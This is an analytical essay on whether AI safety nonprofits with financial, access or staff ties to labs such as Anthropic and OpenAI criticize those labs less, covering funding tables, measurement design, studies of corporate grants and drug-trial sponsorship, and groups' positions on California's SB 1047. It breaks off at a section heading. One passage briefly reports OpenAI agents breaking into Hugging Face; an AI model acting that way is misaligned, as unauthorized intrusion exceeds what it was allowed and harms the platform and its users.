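# Do AI safety organizations tied to frontier labs criticize those labs less? The evidence

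## The claim, the kinds of tie, and what can be measured

AI safety organizations are groups, mostly nonprofits, that try to reduce the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do. Some run experiments on AI systems or test new models for dangerous abilities. Others write policy and lobby for laws. Much of their work concerns frontier labs, the handful of companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organizations and the labs come out of the same small community. Researchers move between them, a few philanthropists have put money into both, and safety groups need a lab's permission to study its newest model before release.

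Critics say these links make the organizations less critical of the labs. The question became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic's founders and many of its staff promised to give away a large part of their shares. The company then went public in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. No known study has directly measured whether such links change what AI safety organizations say. The existing evidence is indirect, and its strength depends on which of several similar-sounding claims it is used to support.

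### Three claims that sound alike

The muting hypothesis is the claim that a tie to a lab causes an organization to criticize that lab less than it would without the tie. A tie here is any link that could give the organization something to lose by criticizing the lab: money, access to models, a contract, shared staff or a close personal relation. The hypothesis is hard to test because testing it would require comparing the organization with a version of itself that never had the tie, which nobody can observe.

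A weaker claim is that tied organizations criticize labs less, for whatever reason. This could be true even if the ties didn't change anyone's behavior. A funder may pick groups that already think well of a lab, and the lab's harshest critics may turn down its money. Social scientists call this selection. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) quotes a forum commenter who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favor charities that suit their interests. This would be selection, because the donors would choose friendly charities and no charity would have to change what it says. Tied groups may also prefer quiet persuasion to public pressure as a strategy.

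Another claim is that a tie to a lab creates a conflict of interest whether or not it changes what anyone says. For example, an accountant who owns shares in a client has a conflict even if every audit is honest.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, shows why these should be kept separate. According to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside the Black Box, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune as an engineer at Skype and led Anthropic's first funding round. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on the rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest disclosure policy. If the essay is accurate, SaferAI has a clear conflict of interest. Yet it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, while keeping Anthropic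 in first place. The downgrades are evidence against a crude version of the muting hypothesis, in which a tied group never criticizes the lab. They are weak evidence against a subtler version, in which it criticizes the lab less than it otherwise would, because nobody knows what score an untied rater using the same method would have given. The first-place ranking isn't clear evidence of muting either, since Anthropic may deserve it.

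(The essay needs some care. At one point it gives $336 million as the total that Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has given to all causes, when the true figure runs to billions. But Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, also reports that Tallinn led the $124 million first round.)

The three claims need different evidence. Documents are enough to establish a conflict of interest. Showing a difference in criticism requires counting the criticisms. Testing the muting hypothesis requires evidence of what the organization would have said without the tie, such as its own record from before the tie, the record of a similar group with the same views but no tie, or testimony from someone who held back criticism and says why.

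### The kinds of tie

A direct tie runs to the lab itself. An indirect tie runs through a funder, investor or employee connected to the lab.

Company money is the most obvious direct tie. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates for AI safeguards (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Fortune). It had given half of that by March. The money is for political advocacy, and a group that receives it would find it awkward to campaign against Anthropic.

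Tallinn's support for SaferAI is an example of money from a lab's investors. Money from lab employees works in much the same way, and Anthropic has noticed the problem. The February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing dangerous capabilities, recommends that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An employee's donation gives the reviewer no shares in the company, but it may still give the reviewer a reason to stay on good terms with the people who work there.

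Access to unreleased models is a non-financial tie. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and what risks follow, tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The companies grant this access voluntarily, and no law requires them to continue. For an organization whose main work is testing such models, losing access could hurt more than losing a grant. Access can also extend beyond testing models. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days working on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose to invite them, and outsiders would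 know less about the incident if it had not.

The fourth kind of tie is through staff and family, and Karnofsky is the best-documented example. He co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic.

An organization can have ties to more than one lab, which complicates comparisons. OpenAI has given Redwood access, and Redwood's largest known recent grant came from Coefficient Giving, which has connections to Anthropic. If ties mute criticism, Redwood has a reason to go easy on both companies, so comparing how it treats them would reveal little about whether ties have that effect.

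Ties also differ in strength, which depends on how much the organization would lose without them. The size of a grant is a poor guide to this. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings in which Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Coefficient then gave it a $36.6 million grant in November 2025. An organization with finances like these depends on a few decisions by a few people. The share of its annual budget that one source supplies is a better measure of a tie's strength than a yes-or-no label.

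### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It developed alongside effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. It is separate from Anthropic and receives no funding from it, but it counts as an indirect tie because of the people around it.

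Karnofsky started Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders. He joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported the following month. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (2025), and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

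Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally, according to an Associated Press story on KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* gives the stake's reported value as about $500 million and describes the recipient as Moskovitz's own charity.

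The current size of the stake is unclear. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's prospectus omits investors who hold less than 5% and are not selling; the only large holders it lists are Amazon and Alphabet. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in late 2025, the highest valuation among the rounds Singh lists for that year, and at about $1.5 trillion at the listing. If the $500 million figure was based on a valuation of $183 billion or less, and if the nonprofit has kept its shares, they would now be worth roughly $4 billion or more, minus any dilution from new share issues. Both assumptions are very uncertain.

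The transfer removed the couple's personal gain, but it may not have removed the financial interest in Anthropic, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the share price rises. It is unclear from the public accounts whether any of that money will pay for Coefficient's grants.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then ask for an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* therefore overstates the problem when it says that no mechanism exists to keep Karnofsky's position from influencing grants. A grant investigator who counted him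 as a close friend would have to disclose the friendship where it overlapped with a grant. But the policy applies to staff, so it does not cover Karnofsky, who has left, and its public summary does not mention what the main donors own.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the suspicion. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He may well be right about how Coefficient makes its decisions, but the muting hypothesis could still hold. A grantee that suspects its funder would dislike an attack on Anthropic has a reason to hold back, even if the grantee is mistaken.

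### How much money is involved

The table gives estimates for six of the larger funders of AI safety. The 2025 figures come mostly from public grant lists and the funders' own statements.

| Funder | Source of the money and link to a lab | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna; early investors in Anthropic | $400 million | $1 billion |
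| Longview Philanthropy | Many donors, whom it advises; links depend on the donor | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn; led Anthropic's first funding round | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; he is an investor in Anthropic | $10 million | $20 million |
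| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient supplied about three quarters of the 2025 total for these six. The 2026 figures are less certain. The Longview figure doubles the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure extrapolates from $130 million in grants. Coefficient's $1 billion is probably too high. Berger expects about $2 billion in grants across all causes this year, and roughly half of that goes to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, so $1 billion for this field would leave nothing for animal welfare or anything else. Even if the 2026 total is heavily discounted, funding for the field is set to at least double in a single year.

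The middle column matters more here. Three of the six funders get money from people who invested in Anthropic, and a fourth is funded by OpenAI stock. It is therefore hard to find a sizable organization with no direct or indirect tie to any lab. In comparisons of "tied" and "untied" groups, "untied" usually means "less tied".

Much larger sums may follow. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the November offer price of $83 a share. That is consistent with Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*, which values the founders' combined holdings at $138.9 billion. The pledge was worth about $118 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

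These pledges are not binding. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients or dates. Employees' pledges look firmer. About half the staff are in a program that adds one to three company shares for each share they pledge to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which Anthropic would add about $53 billion.

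Most of this money will probably go to other causes, such as global health. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small share would transform it. One percent of the founders' pledge is worth $1.1 billion at the offer price, nearly three times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

The donors hold this wealth in Anthropic stock, so the sums rise and fall with the share price. An organization hoping for such a gift has some stake in the company's fortunes before it receives any money. TNW adds that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinizing AI companies just when the case for scrutiny is strongest.

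Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late that year for much of theirs. So if tied groups were mild toward Anthropic before then, the new money can have influenced them only because they expected it. The delay also lets anyone test for an effect by comparing how often likely recipients criticize Anthropic now and after the donations arrive.

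### Who accepts what

Organizations differ in whose money they will accept. Transformer asked about this in March 2026 and found that METR had the strictest rules. METR does not accept money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. As written, the rule would allow a gift from an ordinary engineer at a lab, but METR says it has been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its real and perceived impartiality.

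Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI capabilities, accepts money from large labs. Three other organizations had no published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from frontier lab employees: the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; FAR AI, a research nonprofit; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field and among the most critical of the labs. Having no published policy doesn't mean that an organization takes such donations. According to Transformer, MIRI was unlikely to receive them, so it might never have needed a policy.

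Transformer discloses its own ties. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Its publisher does not accept corporate contributions from frontier AI developers or, at present, personal donations from their employees.

These policies cover only money. METR refuses funding from labs but still depends on them for access, so it would be a mistake to code it as untied because no labs are on its donor list.

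### What can be counted

Criticism isn't one quantity. Several things about it can change, and a tie might affect some and leave others alone.

- Positions on bills. An organization can support a bill, oppose it or abstain, meaning that it takes no public position where one was possible. Bills have fixed texts and dates, and letters of support are often public, so this is the easiest outcome to code. It says most when the lab and its critics want different things. If Anthropic backs a bill, a tied group's support for the same bill tells us nothing about muting.
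- Frequency, or how often an organization criticizes a lab.
- Severity. Asking a lab for more detail is mild. Saying that it broke a promise is harsher, and calling for it to stop training models is harsher still. Coders should rate the text without knowing who wrote it.
- The lab named. "Companies are weakening their commitments" costs a group little with any one company. The same sentence with Anthropic's name in it might cost more.
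- Speed. A criticism that appears a month after the event, when reporters have moved on, has less effect than one on the same day.
- The speaker. An organization may stay silent while its employees criticize a lab from personal accounts. A count of official statements would record silence there, and a count of employees' posts would record plenty of criticism.

All of these measures have to account for silence. A raw count of criticisms mostly measures how much an organization publishes. The right denominator is the number of opportunities to criticize, meaning events or bills on which the organization could have spoken. Suppose that in one year a newsletter criticizes Anthropic on twelve of sixty such occasions and a research group does so on three of six. The newsletter publishes four times as many criticisms, but it is critical 20% of the time and the research group 50%.

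Deciding what counts as an opportunity to criticize a lab takes judgment. A group that works on biological weapons has not "stayed silent" when it says nothing about a lab's treatment of its staff. One rule counts every event that falls within an organization's stated mission. A narrower rule counts only those events for which the organization commented on a similar event at another lab. The narrower rule gives better evidence, because the comment on the other lab shows that the group had the time and expertise to speak, but it leaves fewer cases. Under either rule, researchers should settle the list of events before they look at who said what, because otherwise they could too easily pick events that give the answer they expected. Some silences will also have a legal cause, such as a contract that forbids the organization to speak.

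These counts omit private criticism. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI presumably told its staff things that never appeared in their public report, and outsiders can't know how blunt they were. A group with close ties to a lab can object privately to someone there, while a group without them can only publish, so public counts will understate how much tied groups object overall. They are still the right counts if the concern is the public record, because legislators and journalists don't learn of objections made in private. By that measure, a tie that leads a group to object privately instead of publicly has reduced its criticism, even if the lab hears all of it.

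### The double comparison

The simplest test compares how often tied and untied groups criticize the same lab. Its weakness is that tied groups may be mild toward everyone. A better test looks at how each kind of group treats the lab in question against how it treats other labs. Call the lab with the tie A and the other labs B. Let T(A) and T(B) be the percentage of opportunities on which tied groups criticized them, and U(A) and U(B) the same for untied groups. The double comparison is then

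*D* = (T(A) − T(B)) − (U(A) − U(B))

and the muting hypothesis predicts that *D* is negative.

Suppose, as an invented example, that tied groups criticize lab A on 20% of opportunities and other labs on 40%. Untied groups criticize lab A on 50% and other labs on 60%. The simple test gives a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups on lab A. But the tied groups are also 20 points milder toward the other labs, where they have no ties. *D* is (20 − 40) − (50 − 60), or −10, so only 10 of the 30 points are specific to lab A.

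Subtraction can mislead when one set of groups criticizes much less overall than the other. Suppose the tied groups are half as critical of everybody, at 25% for lab A and 30% for the rest. *D* is then +5, which wrongly suggests that the tie made them harsher when it had no effect. Ratios avoid this problem. Dividing T(A)/T(B) by U(A)/U(B) gives 1 in the second example and 0.6 in the first, and muting would produce a value below 1. Because there are few events to count in AI safety, it makes sense to report both *D* and the ratio.

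A negative *D* can also arise because tied groups are especially critical of lab A's rivals, so the separate rates should always appear next to *D*. The method only works with groups tied to one lab and not to the others, which rules out Redwood and probably METR.

The double comparison accounts for a group that criticizes every lab mildly, but not for a sincere belief that one lab behaves better than the rest. Many people who work in AI safety, with and without ties to Anthropic, may believe this about Anthropic.

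## What studies of corporate funding in other fields found

Researchers outside AI safety have had thousands of funded organizations to compare, and sometimes tax filings that show who funded them and when. The study closest to the muting hypothesis, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), examined whether companies' charitable grants affect the comments that recipients file on proposed US federal rules. Agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite public comment before making it final. Companies comment, and so do charities, think tanks and campaign groups. An official may take a company's argument more seriously when a nonprofit with no obvious stake makes it too.

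### Who comments after a grant

They collected comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them to grants from corporate foundations, the separate charities through which many large companies give. These foundations must list every grant above $5,000 in their tax returns. The sample covers 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one such grant and had commented on at least one rule. The first outcome is co-commenting, in which a company and a nonprofit comment on the same rule in the same year. A grant counts as recent if it came in that year or the year before.

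Selection is a problem here too, because companies give to nonprofits that work on the same subjects they do. Comparing funded pairs with unfunded pairs would therefore mislead. Bayer, a drug maker, is likely to fund health research groups, and both are likely to comment on health rules whether or not Bayer gives them money.

Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair with itself over time. Suppose a drug company funds a patient charity in 2008 but not in the years around it. The two may comment on the same regulations fairly often even in years without a grant. The statistical model accounts for the pair's usual rate of co-commenting and for years in which everyone commented more, and estimates how far the pair rises above that rate when there is a recent grant. The strictest version also accounts for years in which either organization commented unusually often, as the charity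 might if it hired a policy team in 2008.

| What the comparison holds constant | Extra co-commenting with a recent grant (percentage points) | Relative to the 0.175% average |
|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, and how active each company and nonprofit usually is | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year, and each pair's usual rate | 0.133 | 76% |
| Each pair's usual rate, and each organization's activity in each year | 0.080 | 46% |

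The headline result, the 76% in the third row, is relative to the average over all 122 million combinations of company, nonprofit and year, most of which pair unrelated organizations. Raymond Fisman, a co-author, describes it in a plain-language summary as a rise relative to the same pair's years without a grant. The study does make that comparison, but it expresses the difference as a percentage of the overall average. Funded pairs co-comment far more than average to begin with. The first row implies that they do so about 1.3% of the time when a grant is recent, so an extra 0.133 percentage points would be a rise of roughly 11% on their own usual rate. This is a rough calculation, since the pairs whose funding starts and stops may not be typical, but the effect on an ordinary grantee is probably much smaller than 76%.

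Nearly nine tenths of the raw gap disappears between the first and third rows of the table, which gives some idea of how much selection there is. But some of that drop may not be selection. A nonprofit that gets money from the same company every year has no unfunded years to compare with, so if steady funding has shaped what it files, the model counts that influence as part of the pair's usual rate. The same would be true of an AI safety group that has had one main funder since it was founded.

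The timing of the grants offers some support for a causal reading. In the strictest version of the analysis, a grant made the year before a comment predicts that the company and the nonprofit will comment on the same rule, but a grant made the year after does not. If the two were just becoming interested in the same issues, grants from both years should predict it.

### What the comments contain

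Two organizations can comment on the same rule and disagree about it, so Bertrand and colleagues also measured how similar the comments were. They did this in four steps:

1. They merged everything an organization filed on a rule in a given year into one document.
2. They counted the words, ignoring their order, and gave more weight to words that appear in few documents. "Mortgage" then counts for much more than "the".
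3. They used a technique called latent semantic analysis to turn the counts into a list of numbers for each document. It picks up which words tend to occur together, so two documents can score as similar even if they use somewhat different words for the same subject.
4. They treated each list as a direction in space and measured the angle between the company's document and the nonprofit's. A smaller angle means more similar text.

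They then compared each pair with itself, as before, and found that the two comments were 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar than usual after a recent grant. This effect is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would move a pair from the middle to about the 52nd percentile. It is also uncertain, since even with about 71,000 pairs of comments the estimate is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Comparing similar companies and similar nonprofits before the same agency gives 3.2%. Removing each organization's habitual writing style raises the two figures slightly, to 6.5% and 4.0%.

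Two comments can use similar words but take opposite positions. To check for this, the researchers scored each comment for negative language and tested whether a grant moved the nonprofit's tone closer to the company's or further from it. They found no effect in either direction. They conclude that grantees are not borrowing their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, which seems right. But if grants changed nonprofits' positions, we might also expect the tone to converge, and it didn't. I wouldn't put much weight on this either way, because the word list was designed for corporate finance and some of the comments are about topics such as milk substitutes in school meals.

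Regulators seem to respond when a company's grantees comment on a rule as well as the company. When an agency publishes a final rule, it also discusses the comments it received. This discussion was about 16% of a standard deviation closer to a company's comment when one of the company's recent grantees had commented too. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the agency also cited those companies by name about 33% more often, but the estimate is much smaller across all agencies. Accounting for the company's lobbying spending did not change these results. The evidence on cause is weaker here, because a company that cares a lot about a rule may both write a more careful comment and mobilize its grantees.

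### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Nonprofits may change what they file to please a donor, or the company may find nonprofits that already agree with it about an upcoming rule and fund them so they can say so. Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time can't fully rule out the second explanation, a selection effect, because a grant may follow a temporary agreement rather than cause it.

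Individual cases point both ways. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the conference filed comments supporting the company's position, copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The conference's director later said that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utility, which strongly suggests that the funding influenced the conference's position.

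The evidence on the Greenlining Institute is less clear. The institute campaigns for access to housing and credit for minority communities, and it received $150,000 from Bank of America in 2010. The next year, both objected to a proposed rule on mortgage lending. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* quotes Greenlining's chief executive as saying that funding had never influenced its advocacy. She sees similarities between a bank's comments and Greenlining's recommendations as a sign that Greenlining has persuaded the bank. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but a similarity score can't show which organization changed its position.

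### The missing criticism

The bigger limitation is that this evidence covers speech that agrees with the donor, while the muting hypothesis is about criticism that never appears. A nonprofit that accepts a grant and then decides not to file an objection leaves no text to analyze. The co-commenting figures would include it as a grantee that didn't co-comment, which would count against the main finding. Grants could therefore have more influence than the study detects. The researchers argue from differences between expert grantees and others that "hush money" doesn't explain their results. That may be true of the comments they observed, but it doesn't show how many comments were never written.

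Some of their case studies do involve groups that went silent or lost funding for speaking. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several US states and cities. It dropped the effort in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. When the St. Louis branch of the NAACP criticized fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, Peabody Coal stopped funding it and explained, "We only give money to our friends". The branch had already spoken, but other grantees who hear a story like that may decide not to criticize their funders. Journalists, courts and campaigners uncovered cases like these because they looked bad, so the cases show that such things happen, but not how often.

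The study's donors also differ from most donors in AI safety. It covers only corporate foundations, leaving out companies' direct gifts and executives' personal gifts because the researchers couldn't trace them. Gifts from Anthropic's employees, or from an early investor such as Moskovitz, are closer to those personal gifts than to foundation grants. A corporate foundation may coordinate its grants with the company's lobbyists, which an engineer giving away shares is unlikely to do.

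### Drug trials and patient groups

Medicine has a much larger literature on sponsorship, and its usual outcome, whether a study favors the sponsor's product, is closer to criticism. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the other studies had favorable conclusions, about 67% of the industry-sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

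The industry studies did slightly better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment) and about the same on the other standard checks of study quality. Cochrane concludes that these checks don't catch an industry bias. Some of the gap could be selection, because companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. But Cochrane also found that conclusions matched the results less often in industry-sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers), which selection wouldn't easily explain.

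A separate Cochrane review found a similar pattern in systematic reviews, which pool existing studies instead of running new ones. Systematic reviews with financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely as those without to favor the treatment in their conclusions (a ratio of 1.98, with an interval of 1.26 to 3.11). The Cochrane review found no evidence that their results differed, but only two studies had checked. If this pattern holds for AI safety, a group tied to a lab might report the same test results as a group without ties but interpret them more favorably to the lab.

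The share of funding that comes from the sponsor may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison is between different trials, so it can't show that a second funder would have changed the results.

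Patient organizations are a better analogue than drug trials because they are nonprofits that speak about the companies that fund them, but the evidence on them is thin. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* reports that an earlier systematic review found four studies of funding and the positions that patient groups took on controversial issues. Industry-funded groups generally sided with their sponsors. However, companies are more likely to fund groups that already share their priorities, so the agreement may have come before the funding. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, another systematic review, reports that most patient organizations receive industry money but that its effect on their views "remains unclear". The evidence is somewhat better for individuals who speak at regulatory hearings. Speakers with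 financial ties were more likely to favor approving a drug.

### Technology companies and academics

Research on technology funding mostly measures how common ties are rather than their effects. In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla compared Big Tech's funding of academics to the tobacco industry's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces their finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. That finding can't show whether the money changed anyone's work, and because ties are so common, there are few untied academics to compare with.

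Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, come closer to measuring an effect. They found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. The pattern came from a fairly small group of scientists rather than from broad contact between the field and the companies.

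The industry-linked studies also concentrated on particular topics, according to UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). For example, they looked more at why individuals share misinformation than at the role of the platforms and their algorithms, according to a summary from the journal *Science* reposted on the website Ftrain. Even if every one of those studies is sound, the literature as a whole could still give the platforms too little scrutiny. An AI safety group could likewise publish honest work for years on how criminals misuse AI and never examine how labs treat their own commitments. A count of critical statements would miss this unless it also recorded the topics that the group didn't cover. As with the medical studies, though, nobody knows whether the money changed what these researchers studied or went to researchers who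 already had those interests.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) studies AI research specifically, but it measures citation patterns and provides no evidence about criticism. Papers with Big Tech funding get more citations, and their citation patterns are more insular and lean more toward recent work.

### What carries over to AI safety

None of these studies measured AI safety groups, but they can provide a starting expectation. I expect money to make some difference, and selection to account for much of any raw gap between tied and untied groups. Several features of AI safety should shift that expectation, though not all in the same direction.

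The effect is probably larger in AI safety because the field has few funders. A national charity with hundreds of donors can afford to lose one corporate grant, but a group that gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving has few other funders to ask.

Unlike a drug company's charitable foundation, labs also control access to what researchers study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and hold the data that scientists need to study their products. In AI safety, the equivalent is access to unreleased models. Most of the studies above track money, so they would miss a tie like METR's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted collaboration as a tie, so they would be more likely to flag it.

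The biggest difference between AI safety and these other fields is that AI safety donors often share their grantees' worries. A utility that funds a civil rights group wants something the group may not otherwise care about, such as weaker energy efficiency rules. Many AI safety donors, including some who work at labs or have invested in them, think advanced AI is dangerous and want more regulation. A grantee that echoes such a donor may call for rules that bind the donor's own company. If funding does mute criticism, it would then do so only on questions where the donor and outside critics disagree, such as whether Anthropic should be building frontier models at all. But shared worries could also make it easier for grantees to hold back, because someone who believes the donor is on the right side can see keeping quiet as teamwork.

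Weak evidence also suggests that research and policy groups, which make up much of AI safety, are harder to sway. Bertrand and colleagues found that grants did less to prompt comments from these groups than from other nonprofits, but the result was marginally significant at best.

AI safety is a small enough field that a study of this kind would probably miss an effect of the size found in federal rulemaking, even if it were present throughout the field. The 6.1% rise in text similarity was barely distinguishable from zero with 71,000 pairs of comments. With 700 pairs, which would be a lot for AI policy filings, the margin of error would be about ten times as wide.

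## Positions on SB 1047 and other AI legislation

California's SB 1047 is the most useful bill so far for comparing how AI safety organizations behave. The labs disagreed about it in 2024, and legislative committees published lists of the groups that supported and opposed it.

### What the bill required and where the labs stood

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model and build in a way to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers could not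 have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside audits would have become mandatory in 2028. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a state office called the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, or 30% for a repeat violation.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, Fortune (2024) reported when the Assembly passed the bill in August. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters story on ThePrint. Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, supported the bill.

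Anthropic initially took a position somewhere in between, offering that summer to support the bill if the legislature changed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, it wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division and limit penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to drop a rule requiring large cloud providers to verify their customers' identities.

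Wiener amended the bill on August 15 and gave Anthropic part of what it had asked for. He removed the division and greatly narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred, but kept the customer checks. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It still had doubts about the audits, injunctions before any harm had occurred, and whistleblower protections that it considered too broad.

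Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) said Anthropic had called the bill "good on balance". That is a generous reading of Anthropic's hedged letter, but it probably has little to do with ties to the company, because any coalition has a reason to exaggerate a well-known company's support.

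### Which safety organizations took a position

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) published a list of supporters and opponents for its hearing on April 2, and the Assembly committee published another for June 18. About fifteen AI safety organizations appear as supporters on the June list:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, both sponsors of the bill;
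- the research nonprofits Redwood Research, FAR AI and Apart Research;
- ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains new researchers;
- The Future Society, Gladstone AI, the Civic AI Security Program, the Kira Center, Safe AI Future and Nonlinear;
- the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and student groups at Harvard and MIT.

No AI safety organization appears among the opponents on either list. The opponents were trade and business associations, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

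Several of the supporters had an indirect tie to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, which has funded Redwood, FAR AI, MATS and the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister charity. They endorsed a version of the bill that still contained the Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic later called "too rigid". This is some evidence against a strong form of the muting hypothesis, in which Coefficient's grantees never publicly support more regulation than Anthropic does. The evidence is modest because Anthropic had not yet published its objections when these groups registered their support, so they may not have known they were disagreeing with it.

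The lists are more reliable evidence of who spoke than of who stayed silent. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, supported the bill in April but is missing from the June list. It may not have changed its mind, since groups often have to send a new letter when a bill reaches a new committee. The bill included a public computing cluster that could accept private donations, and in April the institute warned that donations from big technology companies could give them influence over the project and over later regulation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first funding round.

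### Why only a bill the lab opposes can test for muting

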